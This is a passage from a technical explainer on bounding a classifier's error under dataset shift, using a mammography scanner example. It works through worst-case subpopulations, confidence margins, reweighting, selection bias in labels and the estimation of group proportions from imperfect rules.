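Comparing networks by the worst-case measure thus identified the best one without using any of the later images. This supports using the measure to compare models but does not test whether the bound held. The measure also used log loss rather than the error rate, and Li and colleagues attribute part of the ordinary DenseNet's poor result to overconfidence. They left a thorough study of error rates to future work.

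### Are the worst cases too pessimistic?

*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) had already proposed a version in which the user specifies which variables keep the same distribution, such as patients' ages and diseases, and which can change, such as whether a patient gets a laboratory test. The method then looks for the subpopulation of a given share on which the classifier does worst, considering only subpopulations in which the fixed variables have the same distribution as in the source.

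Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, object that even these worst cases can be implausible. In their example, half of all patients are sick, and doctors order a test for 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy. A classifier predicts who is sick from the test result and from whether a doctor ordered the test at all. The assumed distribution of test results implies roughly these error rates:

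| Group | Source proportion | Group error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, tested | 36.5% | 7% |
| Sick, not tested | 13.5% | 100% |
| Healthy, tested | 13.5% | 69% |
| Healthy, not tested | 36.5% | 0% |

Doctors mostly test the sick, so the classifier has learned to call every untested patient healthy and most tested patients sick. Its overall error is 25%. Suppose testing may change while half the patients remain sick, and the user asks for the worst subpopulation with a share of 20%. Since 27% of the sick were not tested, this subpopulation can leave out every sick patient who was tested. Similarly, it can leave out every healthy patient who was not tested. The worst case is then a hospital that tests all of its healthy patients and none of its sick ones, where the error would be 84%. No hospital works like this, even though a share of 20% sounds moderate.

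Thams and colleagues suggest describing the possible changes directly. In the example, they add one number to the log-odds that a doctor tests any given patient, and a second number for sick patients only. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of a test and the probability of no test.) The user limits both numbers, looks at the worst case, and tightens the limits if that case is unrealistic. Without limits, the worst case is again the absurd hospital. When they limited the second number to between −1 and 1, the worst hospital tested nobody and had an error of 50%. When they allowed only changes that affect all patients alike and lower the overall testing rate by at most 20 percentage points, the worst error was 31%, not far above the original 25%.

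The improvement from 84% to 31% came entirely from the user's judgement about what hospitals might do. If that judgement is wrong, the final figure is too low, and Thams and colleagues warn that a worst case can be misleadingly optimistic if it leaves out important real changes. The worst case is also hard to find when there are many variables. They approximate the loss by a quadratic function of the changes, which is quick to maximise. In a test on synthetic faces with 31 adjustable numbers, this method found changes that lowered a classifier's accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average, while a direct search on reweighted data lowered it to 88.9%. Neither search rules out a larger drop within the limits, so the results show that accuracy can fall this far but do not give a strict bound.

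Users of known groups can refine their limits in the same way and still get a strict bound. The worst mix under the fivefold limit, for example, has no scans from scanner A. If a hospital knows that A takes at least 30% of its scans, adding this constraint lowers the bound from 11% to 0.30 × 4% + 0.45 × 8% + 0.25 × 20% = 9.8%.

Defenders of worst-case subpopulations similarly suggest choosing fewer attributes to define them. When Li and colleagues defined subpopulations of satellite images by year and region alone, the worst-case loss was less pessimistic, but it rose sharply when they added land-use type. Thams and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary. Setting a subpopulation share requires no theory of how the population might change, so this approach may reveal a weakness nobody thought to look for.

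A little evidence also suggests that such worst cases can be realistic. Subbaswamy and colleagues studied a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, using data from 10,000 patients at a hospital that ordered a certain laboratory test for 11% of patients. A second hospital had similar patients but ordered the test for 23%. Among subpopulations making up 39% of the first hospital's data, the one where the model performed worst also had a testing rate of 23%. The model was about as accurate at the second hospital as it was estimated to be in that subpopulation. But this is a single comparison between hospitals in the same health network, and the researchers needed the second hospital's testing rate to choose the 39% share. The model also lost little accuracy even in that worst case, so the comparison provides little evidence about more extreme ones.

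The method behind this estimate is in dispute. Subbaswamy and colleagues use a two-stage estimator with a correction like the one described above, but they estimate the cutoff η separately, on the same data as the first model. Li and colleagues argue that the correction then fails to remove the bias and that the proof is wrong, which would undermine the confidence intervals. The objection may be weaker than it sounds, because the correct η minimises the formula for W_α, and near a minimum a small error in η has almost no effect. The dispute concerns estimation with complex or continuous attributes. For a short list of recorded groups, the developers can calculate the worst case directly from the group error rates and source proportions.

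## How large a margin do limited labelled data require?

The bounds so far treated the group error rates as known. But the 20% for scanner C comes from 100 errors in 500 scans, and another 500 scans from the same machines could easily have produced 90 errors or 110. The network's expected error of 9.4% therefore needs a margin, an amount added to the estimate so that the result is an upper bound with a stated probability. With a probability of 95%, the bound would be high enough in at least 95% of repetitions of the test. The network has counted its own scans, so its proportions can be treated as exact for now.

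### The variance of the reweighted error

A single scan from group g is wrong with probability e_g, which gives it a variance of e_g(1 − e_g). Averaging over n_g independent scans divides this by n_g, and multiplying the average by q_g multiplies its variance by q_g². The groups' samples are independent of each other, so their variances add up:

variance = sum over g of q_g² e_g(1 − e_g) / n_g.

| Scanner | q_g² | e_g(1 − e_g) | n_g | Variance (millionths) |
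|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0.0384 | 7,000 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.1225 | 0.0736 | 2,500 | 3.6 |
| C | 0.0625 | 0.16 | 500 | 20.0 |
| All | | | | 24.5 |

The standard error is the square root of the total variance, about 0.495 percentage points. That is twice the standard error of the advertised 5.8%. Scanner C accounts for 82% of the variance because it has the highest error rate and very few labelled scans for its share of the target.

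Another 500 labelled scans from C would lower the standard error to 0.38 points, while another 500 from A would barely change it. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman showed that the variance is smallest when a survey's sample is divided among groups in proportion to each group's population share times its standard deviation. By that rule, the developers should have divided their 10,000 labels into 2,870 scans from A, 3,470 from B and 3,660 from C. The standard error would then have been 0.27 points, but they would have had to know this customer's mix in advance.

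### Three ways to calculate the bound

The simplest method assumes the estimate is normally distributed. A normal variable falls more than 1.645 standard errors below its mean only 5% of the time, so the margin is 1.645 × 0.495 = 0.8 points and the bound is 10.2%. Survey statisticians use the same approximation, and *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Proportions under Stratified Random Sampling* (2023) recommends it when every group's sample is moderate to large. The approximation should be accurate here because each group has at least 100 errors.

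Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that holds for any sample size. It applies to sums of independent quantities with limited ranges. Each scan from group g adds either 0 or q_g/n_g to the reweighted error, which leads to

margin = square root of [ (ln 20)/2 × sum over g of q_g²/n_g ],

where 20 is 1/0.05. For the network, the margin is 1.7 points and the bound 11.1%. The formula doesn't contain the error rates, so it has to allow for the largest possible variance, 0.25 per scan, which occurs at an error rate of 50%. With that variance, even the normal approximation would give a margin of 1.15 points. The remaining difference is the price of a guarantee that doesn't depend on the normal distribution.

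The developers could also apply Hoeffding's inequality to each scanner separately. They allow each of the three limits a 5%/3 chance of failing, so that the chance of any failing is at most 5% (the Bonferroni correction). The upper limits are then 5.7% for A, 10.9% for B and 26.4% for C, and weighting them by the network's proportions gives 12.7%. This bound is higher because it adds the full margin to every scanner's error rate, as if the test had understated all three by that much. In a weighted sum, an underestimate for one scanner and an overestimate for another partly cancel out.

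The separate limits, however, hold for every mix at once, so the developers can publish them and let each hospital insert its own proportions.

All three methods assume that the scans within a group are independent. Several scans of the same woman are not, and they contain less information than the same number of scans of different women.

### Exact limits, and groups with no errors

The binomial distribution, which describes the number of errors in n independent cases, gives a better limit for a single group. The exact upper limit is the error rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of a result at least as good as the observed one. With the Bonferroni correction, the exact limits are about 4.5% for A, 9.2% for B and 24.1% for C.

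| Method | Margin (points) | Bound on the network's error |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.8 | 10.2% |
| Hoeffding, weighted sum | 1.7 | 11.1% |
| Exact binomial, each group | 1.7 | 11.1% |
| Hoeffding, each group | 3.3 | 12.7% |

The exact limits give as low a bound as the single Hoeffding inequality and can still be used for any mix of groups. For example, with these limits, the bound on error rises from 11% to 13% for any hospital where no scanner's share grows more than fivefold.

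The choice of method matters most in small groups. Suppose the developers obtain 30 labelled scans from scanner D and the classifier reads all of them correctly. The variance formula then gives zero, so the normal approximation would put the error rate on D at 0% with no margin. The bootstrap, which resamples the data, gives the same result because every resample also contains no errors. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) found that bootstrap intervals in small groups are often too narrow for much the same reason.

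The exact limit is the rate u at which 30 correct scans in a row have a probability of 5%:

(1 − u)^30 = 0.05, so u = 9.5%.

For these 30 scans, Hoeffding's inequality would give a bound of 22%. If D supplies 10% of the target scans, as before, the 30 scans reduce the undetermined part of the target error from ten points to about one. For larger samples, u is close to 3/n. To show that the error rate is below 1%, the developers would need 299 scans without an error.

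Many researchers use Wilson intervals, which are slightly narrower. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that these and the similar Jeffreys intervals gave the best balance of width and reliability on simulated right-or-wrong data. But their reliability is approximate. For the 30 scans, all read correctly, the one-sided Wilson limit is 8.3%. If the true error rate were 9%, the classifier would still read all 30 correctly 5.9% of the time, so the limit would be too low slightly more often than the intended 5%.

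### Many small groups

The developers' promise that the error rate at any hospital will be at most 20% also needs a margin. The exact 95% upper limit for scanner C alone is 23.2%, and the limits for A and B are much lower, so the promise rises to 23.2%. No Bonferroni correction is necessary, because the limit for the group with the highest true error rate covers that rate with 95% probability, and the largest limit is at least as high.

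This argument works only if the developers calculate a limit for every group, including those on which the classifier seems to do well. If the classifier made one error on 10 scans from another machine, the observed rate would be half of scanner C's, but the limit would be 39%. Some evaluation software, such as *meval* (2025), lets users set a minimum group size and ignores smaller groups. That may make a report more readable, but when developers calculate a bound, they have to treat an ignored group's error rate as unknown.

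The highest observed error rate is a poor estimate of the highest true rate when there are many small groups, because the group with the highest observed rate is usually one whose sample happened to contain more errors than its true rate would predict. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, divided 5,000 simulated people into between 5 and 150 equal groups and compared several measures of the differences between groups with their true values. Every measure was too high on average, including the gap between the best and worst group, and the excess grew with the number of groups.

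In the following example, 5,000 cases fall into groups of equal size, and the classifier's true error rate is 20% in every group. The last column gives the exact upper limit for a group whose observed rate is also 20%, corrected so that the limits for all groups hold at once.

| Groups | Cases per group | Highest observed rate, on average | Upper limit for a group observed at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
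| 5 | 1,000 | 21.5% | 23.1% |
| 20 | 250 | 24.8% | 27.9% |
| 100 | 50 | 35.1% | 43.2% |

With 100 groups, about half of the 23-point margin is due to the size of the group and half to the correction. A margin is still necessary despite the upward bias, because scanner C is so much worse than A and B that the highest observed rate will almost always be C's own, which is too low about half the time.

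Real datasets can be even less informative. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) reports confidence intervals for balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy in each class. The interval was 21.1 percentage points wide for white patients and between 66.6 and 100 points wide for other groups, so for at least one group it covered almost every possible value.

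Coarser groups have narrower limits, but their error rates are less likely to stay the same, because the mix of cases inside a broad group can change. Experiments are needed to show how much this matters in practice. A user who wants to bound only the reweighted error for one known mix can use finer groups than one who needs a limit for each group. For example, suppose the developers split each scanner's scans by age band, and the target has the same age mix as the source on each scanner. The variance of the reweighted error hardly changes, because each part has fewer cases but also a smaller weight.

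The number of groups can also grow fast, since each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles it. In *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023) prove that any reliable test of whether some group's performance is far from the average needs a number of randomly drawn cases at least proportional to the number of groups. They suggest testing the average gap among the worst-off share of groups instead, the same kind of tail average that Li and colleagues use for subpopulations. This test needs a number of cases at most proportional to the square root of the number of groups, but it can miss a problem confined to a few groups.

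The Bonferroni correction makes margins wider than necessary when groups overlap, as "women", "over 70" and "women over 70" do, because the errors in their estimates tend to be correlated. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap to find margins that account for this. In their simulations, bounds meant to hold for all groups with 90% probability did so in 81% to 87% of trials with 100 to 400 cases, and in 88% to 91% with 1,600. The margins are therefore somewhat too narrow for small samples. The method also helps little when groups do not overlap. For three independent scanners, an exact correction would allow each limit a 1.70% chance of failure instead of Bonferroni's 1.67%.

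None of these corrections covers groups that the developers choose after seeing the errors. If the developers recommend the classifier only for the kinds of scans on which it happened to do well, its observed error rate on those scans is probably lower than its true error rate. *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes* (2026) measured a similar effect in simulations of subgroups selected from the data, where unadjusted 95% bounds held in only 86.6% to 91.8% of runs.

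### Shrinking the weights

Since scanner C causes most of the variance, it is tempting to give it less weight. There is good reason to do this when training a model. Asiaee and Aryan analyse a model trained on two groups, with weight λ on the minority group, whose target share is q. They prove that the expected excess loss on the target is at most

a(λ − q)² + b(λ²/n_1 + (1 − λ)²/n_0),

where n_1 and n_0 are the sizes of the two groups in the training data, and a and b depend on the model and the data. The first term is smallest when λ is the target share and the second when it is the source share, so the best weight lies in between. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts*, had already derived a similar compromise for linear regression.

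Asiaee and Aryan tested this on two public datasets, with the two groups equally common in the target:

| Task and minority share in training | No weighting | Full weighting | Shrunk weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, 10% women | 82.8% | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| Reoffending, 10% Black defendants | 65.2% | 66.5% | 66.8% |
| Income, 1% women, 500 training cases | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.3% |

The figures are accuracies on the target mix. Shrinking the weights helped a little each time, but on the income data a model trained without weighting did nearly as well. In the last row, full weighting lowered accuracy because it relied heavily on about five women.

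An upper bound on the error can be too low if the weights don't match the network's mix. If the developers use weights halfway between the source mix and the network's mix, scanner C's weight falls from 25% to 15% and the estimated error falls to 7.6%. The standard error also falls, to 0.34 points, and the normal approximation gives an upper bound of 8.2%. This would be a correct bound for a hospital with the halfway mix, but it is well below the 9.4% error that the network should expect.

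To use such weights safely, the developers would have to add an upper limit on the bias. The total variation distance between the halfway mix and the network's is 0.15, and the group error rates span 16 points, so the bias could be as large as 2.4 points. Adding those 2.4 points gives 10.6%, which is worse than the 10.2% from the correct weights, even before allowing for uncertainty in the 16-point span.

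Vilfort (2026), in *Robust Inference for Weighted Estimands*, generalizes this adjustment to averages of group-level effects. The method multiplies a measure of the distance between two sets of weights by an upper limit on how much the groups differ, and uses the product to widen the confidence interval. In an experiment on class sizes in 79 Tennessee schools, the ordinary interval ranged from medium to large benefits. The wider interval included effects near zero, even when the mix of schools differed only slightly from the original.

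### Labels that exist only for selected patients

A sampling margin accounts for random variation in which cases are labelled within each group, but not for systematic differences between labelled and unlabelled cases. For instance, the 20% error rate on C might have been measured only on the 40% of women in C whom doctors had sent for further tests. If the classifier errs on 30% of the others, its error rate on C is 26% and the network should expect an overall error of 10.9%, above the 10.2% bound.

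Collecting more labels in the same way would make the bound more misleading. With ten times as many labelled scans from every scanner, the normal approximation would give a bound of 9.7%. But without assumptions about the unlabelled women, the error rate on C could be anywhere from 8% to 68%, and the network's error from 6.4% to 21.4%. Pfohl and colleagues similarly warn that comparisons between groups may be invalid under such selection unless the evaluator makes explicit assumptions about how the selection works.

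Ulichney and Coston assume that among source patients with the same recorded features, whether a label exists is unrelated to the outcome. If a quarter of the women in some age band have labels, for instance, each labelled woman can count as four. Their method multiplies this weight by a second one that accounts for the difference between source and target patients. It also fits a model that predicts the classifier's loss from a patient's features, averages the predictions over the target patients, and uses the weighted labelled cases to correct them.

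The researchers tested the method on intensive-care records from American hospitals, with one hospital as the source and three with different patients as targets. The patients' features were real, but the researchers simulated the outcomes so they would know the true target error. They also simulated the selection, giving labels to about 30% of source patients and making labels rarer for older patients, who had a higher risk. The combined method had the least bias at all three target hospitals. A method that corrected only for the difference between hospitals overestimated the error, and the overestimate grew as selection became stronger. A method that corrected only for selection worked when the source and target were the same hospital but was biased when they differed.

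The advantage was less clear for the total error of the estimates, which includes their random variation. Correcting only for the change of patients did about as well as the combined method at one hospital, as did correcting only for selection at another. At the third, the results were too uncertain to rank the methods. Ulichney and Coston also applied all the methods to real laboratory results, such as signs of heart damage, which exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. The estimates sometimes differed considerably, but the results for untested patients are unknown, so this part of the study cannot show which estimate was right.

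The assumption about selection is the weak point. When the researchers simulated an unrecorded variable that affected both the outcome and the chance of having a label, every method became more biased as the variable's influence grew. Doctors often order tests because of something they notice but do not record, and no one can check directly from the available data whether they did. The surest remedy is to obtain labels for a random sample of the patients whom doctors did not select, even if the sample is small and the resulting margin is wide.

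## How are the group proportions in deployment data estimated?

The margins so far assume that the network's proportions are exact, which is true if it has counted every scan it wants a prediction for. If it looked up the scanner for only a sample of its scans, the proportions also have sampling error.

### Counting a sample of records

Suppose the network looks up 1,000 records at random and finds 400 scans from A, 350 from B and 250 from C. The reweighted error is then an average over these records, in which each counts as its scanner's error rate. The variance due to counting is the variance of those error rates divided by the number of records m:

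counting variance = (1/m) × sum over g of q_g (e_g − R)²,

where R is the reweighted error, 9.4%. This comes to 4.0 millionths, or a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. Scanner B contributes less than 2% of it, because its error rate is close to the average and miscounting it slightly does little harm.

The limited number of labels gave a variance of 24.5 millionths. The records and the labelled scans are separate samples, so their variances add (apart from a negligible product term), and the standard error rises from 0.495 to 0.53 percentage points. With the normal approximation, the bound on the network's error rises from 10.2% to 10.3%. With only 100 records, it would be 10.7%.

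Foresters have used the same sum for decades. *Double Sampling for Stratification* (Chojnacky, 1998) describes how the US Forest Service classifies points on aerial photographs as timberland, woodland, nonforest or water, then sends crews to about one point in 25 to measure the trees. The proportions come from the photographs and the averages come from the ground plots. The variance formula has one term for each, and the term for the proportions is zero when maps give the exact areas. The foresters have an advantage because their ground plots come from the same forest as their photographs, whereas the network's labelled scans come from other hospitals.

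Hoeffding's inequality again gives a bound that doesn't rely on the normal approximation. The exact upper limits for the three scanners were 4.5%, 9.2% and 24.1%, and together they hold with 95% probability. If the network allows a further 1% chance that its 1,000 records mislead it, it must add

(24.1 − 4.5) × square root of [ (ln 100)/(2 × 1,000) ] = 0.9 points.

The bound is then 12.0%, and it holds with a probability of at least 94%. Like the normal approximation, it requires a random sample of records. A thousand consecutive scans from one hospital are not a random sample, and might all come from the same machine.

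### Records with no group

Suppose 10% of the network's scans have no scanner type on record, and the rest have the usual mix. Errors on the scans with complete records make up 0.9 × 9.4% = 8.46% of all scans. The other scans add the fewest errors if they all came from A and the most if they all came from C:

- lowest error: 8.46% + 0.10 × 4% = 8.9%
- highest error: 8.46% + 0.10 × 20% = 10.5%

The width of this range is the missing share times the difference in error rate between the best and worst groups. The range is much narrower than the 8.5% to 18.5% for a network with a tenth of its scans from the untested scanner D, because here every scan comes from a machine with a known error rate. Adding the sampling margin raises the upper bound to about 11.5%. Other knowledge can narrow the range. For example, if the gaps in the records all come from a hospital that never owned a scanner C, the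 highest error is 9.3%.

The calculation assumes that the group error rates also hold for the scans with missing records. They may not hold if, for example, the hospital that fails to record its scanner types also positions its patients badly. A network that suspects this should treat those scans like scans from D.

Leaving out the incomplete records gives 9.4%, which is right if those records have the same mix as the complete ones. A weaker assumption is that they have the same mix as complete records with similar recorded features. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* for an East African health survey in which 19 of 244 pregnant participants refused an HIV test. Those who refused were younger and more educated on average, so the researchers weighted the other 225 to resemble the full group. The weighting changed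 the share of positive tests only from 5.3% to 5.4%. The network could weight its complete records by hospital and year in the same way.

### Groups inferred by an imperfect rule

If the network has no record of scanner types at all, it may be able to infer them. Suppose a program recognises scanner C from the noise in the image. On source scans, where the scanner is known, it flags 90% of the scans from C (its hit rate, h) and 5% of all others (its false-alarm rate, f). On the network's scans it flags 26.25%. If c is C's true share, the flagged scans consist of hits and false alarms:

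flagged share = h × c + f × (1 − c).

Solving for c gives

c = (flagged share − f) / (h − f) = (26.25 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 25%.

The uncorrected 26.25% is fairly close, but this is partly luck. With this rule, the raw count overestimates C's share when the true share is below a third and underestimates it when the true share is above a third.

A worse mistake would be to treat the flagged scans as their own group. In the source, where C is rare, only about half of the flagged scans come from C, and the classifier would get about 12% of them wrong (if, on each scanner, the program's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's). In the network, 86% of the flagged scans come from C, and the classifier would get about 18% wrong. Weighting the source error rates of flagged and unflagged scans by the network's flagged share gives an error of 7.0% instead of 9.4%. Most of the gap arises because C makes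 up a larger share of the flagged scans in the network than in the source.

Epidemiologists call the correction the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper about disease tests. In the HIV survey, 12 of the 225 tests were positive. A separate study found that the test detected 94.1% of infections and gave a negative result for 96.9% of uninfected people. Edwards and colleagues used these rates to correct the prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%. The standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. About four fifths of the variance arose because the separate study included only 32 people without HIV.

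### Why a weak rule gives unstable estimates

The correction divides by h − f, so any error in the flagged share or in the rule's two rates has a larger effect on the estimate as the rule gets worse. The table compares the program with a much weaker one, for a true share of 25% and 1,000 target scans.

| | Strong rule | Weak rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 40% |
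| Flagged share | 26.25% | 45% |
| Standard error of the corrected share, if both rates are known | 1.6 points | 7.9 points |
| Error in the corrected share if the false-alarm rate is really 2 points higher | 1.8 points | 7.5 points |

If the network looked up the scanner for all 1,000 scans, the standard error would be 1.4 points, so the strong rule is nearly as precise as a proper record. If h equals f, the flagged share does not depend on the true share and cannot be used to estimate it.

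The corrected share can also be impossible. If the program flags 3% of a hospital's scans, the formula gives C a share of −2.4%. In *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) say this happens often. They also object that the method treats the test's accuracy as known when it is only an estimate. That objection is not quite fair to the 1978 paper, which includes a variance formula for estimated rates. But the formula relies on a normal approximation, and according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, the confidence interval it produces performs poorly. A negative estimate may be due to chance, in which case zero is the sensible value. If the sample is large, a negative estimate more likely means that the program's rates are wrong for this hospital.

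To bound the error from above, the network needs an upper limit on the share of scans that come from its worst scanner, C. The corrected share is highest when both h and f are at the low end of their plausible ranges. For instance, with h = 85% and f = 3%, C's share would be 28.4%. If A and B split the remaining scans in the same ratio as before, the expected error would be 9.9%.

### Several groups at once

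With more than two groups, the network needs a table of how often the rule assigns a scan from each scanner to each category, known as a confusion matrix. Suppose the program now names one of the three scanners:

| True scanner | Program says A | Program says B | Program says C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| B | 10% | 85% | 5% |
| C | 4% | 6% | 90% |

If it assigns 38.5% of the network's scans to A, 35.25% to B and 26.25% to C, each of these numbers gives an equation, such as

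0.385 = 0.85 q_A + 0.10 q_B + 0.04 q_C.

The three equations have a single solution, 40%, 35% and 25%. Finding it amounts to inverting the matrix.

Someone who cares only about scanner C can merge A and B into "not C" and use the simpler formula here, because the program is equally likely to mistake either for C. If it instead mistook 2% of scans from A and 10% of scans from B for C, the false-alarm rate for "not C" would be 4.1% in the source and 5.7% in the network, where B is more common. The simpler formula would then put C's share at 26.4%. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (2026) makes the general point that a merged class can change even when nothing changes within its parts.

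*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* applies the matrix method to classes, using the classifier's own predictions as the rule, and calls this black-box shift estimation. The classifier may be biased or inaccurate as long as its confusion matrix is invertible. The paper proves that the squared error of the estimated weights q_g/p_g is at most proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix. Here σ takes the place of h − f, and it is zero if the classifier cannot tell some classes apart. Even for a perfect classifier, σ is only the source share of the rarest class, so rare classes also make the estimate less certain. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) also warns that inverting the matrix can amplify small errors in it.

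One remedy is to replace the classifier's decisions with its predicted probabilities, which gives what *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) calls the soft confusion matrix. If a classifier never predicts a rare class, the matrix built from its decisions cannot be inverted, but the classifier may still give that class a higher probability when it is present. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (2019) instead adds a penalty that pulls the estimated shift towards zero. For an upper bound, this has the same drawback as shrinking the weights, since it understates a shift towards the worst group.

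A third approach, the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, doesn't use the matrix. It starts from the source proportions, uses them to calculate how likely each target case is to belong to each class, averages these probabilities to get new proportions, and repeats. It needs well-calibrated probabilities, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the cases given a 70% probability of belonging to a class do belong to it. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes a method that updates the proportions one case at a time, and reports consistently better estimates than EM on two standard sets of small images.

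If the program cannot tell A from B at all, no method will recover their separate shares, but the network can still bound the program's error. With C at 25%, the error is lowest, at 8%, if the other 75% of scans all come from A, and highest, at 11%, if they all come from B.

### The rule's own error rates must carry over

All these corrections assume that the rule makes mistakes at the same rates in the target as in the source. This is true if the cases within each group have the same distribution in both, because the rule's output depends only on the input. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) gives this as the reason why such corrections work when only class proportions change. If we assume only that the classifier's error rate in each group stays the same, the rule's error rates could still change, so a network that infers its groups must also assume that the rule's error rates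 stay the same.

Suppose a software update changes the noise in scanner C's images, so that the program recognises only 70% of them, but the classifier's accuracy stays the same. The program would flag 21.25% of the network's scans, and the formula would put C's share at 19%. The calculated expected error would then be 8.6%, which is 0.8 percentage points too low, and the mistake would not be detectable from these numbers.

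*Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) suggests comparing the corrected shares from two rules as a partial check. If the assumption holds, the shares from any two rules should differ only by sampling error, so a clear disagreement suggests that the assumption is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because one software update may affect both rules in the same way. A better check is to establish the true scanner for a few hundred target scans, which is usually far easier than establishing who has cancer. Mandoline, Chen and colleagues' method, corrects for noisy groups, but it also depends on what the user knows about the noise. None of these methods helps with subgroups that nobody recorded, because no one can measure how well a rule detects them.

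### Groups that include the label

Many benchmarks define each group by a class and another attribute. The best known is Waterbirds, in which researchers pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto pictures of water or land. The four groups are the combinations of bird and background. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, and classifiers that rely on the background often misclassify waterbirds on land.

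A user can count the backgrounds in unlabelled target images, but not the waterbirds. The worst-group error is still a valid bound, but the reweighted error can't be estimated without a further assumption. This is because the same inputs could come with different labels, as Chen, Zaharia and Zou point out in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022).

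*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* and Cheng and colleagues both make the usual assumption that the inputs have the same distribution in source and target within each combination of attribute and class. Under this assumption, the prevalence of cancer on each scanner may change, but new scans of cancers from scanner C must look like earlier ones from that scanner.

The 500 labelled scans from scanner C might break down as follows:

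| Scanner C | Scans | Recalled | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 50 | 31 | 19 | 38% |
| No cancer | 450 | 81 | 81 | 18% |

The classifier recommends recalling 62% of the women with cancer and 18% of those without, or 22.4% overall. If nothing is known about the prevalence of cancer among the network's women on scanner C, the error rate there could be anywhere between 18% and 38%. But the network can see how many of them the classifier recalls. If it is 26.8%, the correction gives a prevalence of

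(26.8 − 18) / (62 − 18) = 20%,

twice the source figure. The error rate on C is then 0.20 × 38% + 0.80 × 18% = 22%. If nothing has changed on A and B, the network's expected error is 9.9%.

*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* proves that this works for any number of groups. With v_g for the target prevalence, s_g for the sensitivity and f_g for the false-alarm rate in group g,

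target error = sum over g of q_g [ v_g (1 − s_g) + (1 − v_g) f_g ].

The user estimates s_g and f_g from the source labels, and q_g from the unlabelled target data. Applying the correction to the target data then gives v_g. The user has to run the correction separately within each group, because the overall sensitivity changes with the mix of scanners, and a single correction over all scans would then fail.

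The random error in the estimated prevalence shrinks with the square root of the number of unlabelled cases in the group, and grows as s_g − f_g gets smaller. On scanner C this difference is 44 points, so each point of error in the recall share causes 2.3 points of error in the estimated prevalence. With 250 unlabelled scans from C, the estimated prevalence of 20% has a standard error of almost 8 points. The estimated error rate on C is less sensitive, with a standard error of 2.5 points, compared with 1.8 when the network assumed that prevalence was still 20%. Most of the uncertainty in the error rate comes from having only 50 labelled cancers, and even unlimited unlabelled scans would reduce its standard error only to 2.1 points.

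In the paper's simulations, about 500 unlabelled cases per group were enough to adjust a classifier so that the shares of positive predictions in two groups differed by less than 5 percentage points. EM and black-box estimation did about equally well. A classifier that separates the classes poorly would need more cases. In the experiment on income data, the researchers created the shift by resampling people within each combination of gender and income, which guaranteed that the central assumption held.

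Cheng and colleagues use the inputs instead of the classifier's decisions. They first fit a model on the source data that predicts the class from all features. Then they look for weights that make the source inputs resemble the target inputs as closely as possible. The weights may depend only on the class and the attribute, and their logarithm must be linear in the attribute within each class. Linearity does not restrict an attribute with two values, such as land and water, but it could be wrong for age. The method also requires the other features to help predict the class among cases with the same attribute, much as the correction requires s_g and f_g to differ.

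In a simulation with four groups whose proportions changed drastically, the true share of positives in the target was 40%. With 500 source and 500 target cases, the estimates were nearly unbiased, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true share in 93.8% of runs. The intervals were 16 percentage points wide on average, about twice as wide as intervals based on 500 labelled target cases. Ignoring the shift gave an average estimate of 51%.

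In the Waterbirds dataset, 22.2% of the target images showed waterbirds. Three versions of the method, all given the background of each image, estimated this share at 21.2%, 23.0% and 24.1%, and all three confidence intervals included the true value. The estimate that ignored the shift was 31.6%. This is good evidence that the method can estimate a class share that nobody has counted. But Waterbirds is a favourable case, since researchers made both the source and target images by pasting the same kinds of birds onto the same kinds of backgrounds.

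In hospitals, the false-alarm rate isn't guaranteed to stay the same on a new scanner. Suppose the prevalence on scanner C is still 10%, but noisier images have raised the false-alarm rate from 18% to 22.9%. The classifier would again recall 26.8% of the women, and the correction would again give a prevalence of 20% and an error rate of 22%, but the true error rate would be 24.4%. In the mammography study, the recall rate rose when clinics moved to newer machines, so applying the correction there could have shown a rise in cancer prevalence when only the images had changed.

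## How close do group-based estimates come to measured accuracy?

Researchers can test a label-free estimate on labeled target data by hiding the labels, estimating the classifier's accuracy, and comparing the estimate with the measured accuracy. Chen and colleagues did this for Mandoline, their method for weighting source results by groups. Their results date from 2021, so the classifiers are old, but few later studies have made the same comparison.

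### How Mandoline works

The user begins by writing yes-or-no rules that sort cases into groups, such as "the photograph is blurred" or "the text contains the word 'not'". Unlike scanner types, these groups can overlap. Mandoline then takes three steps:

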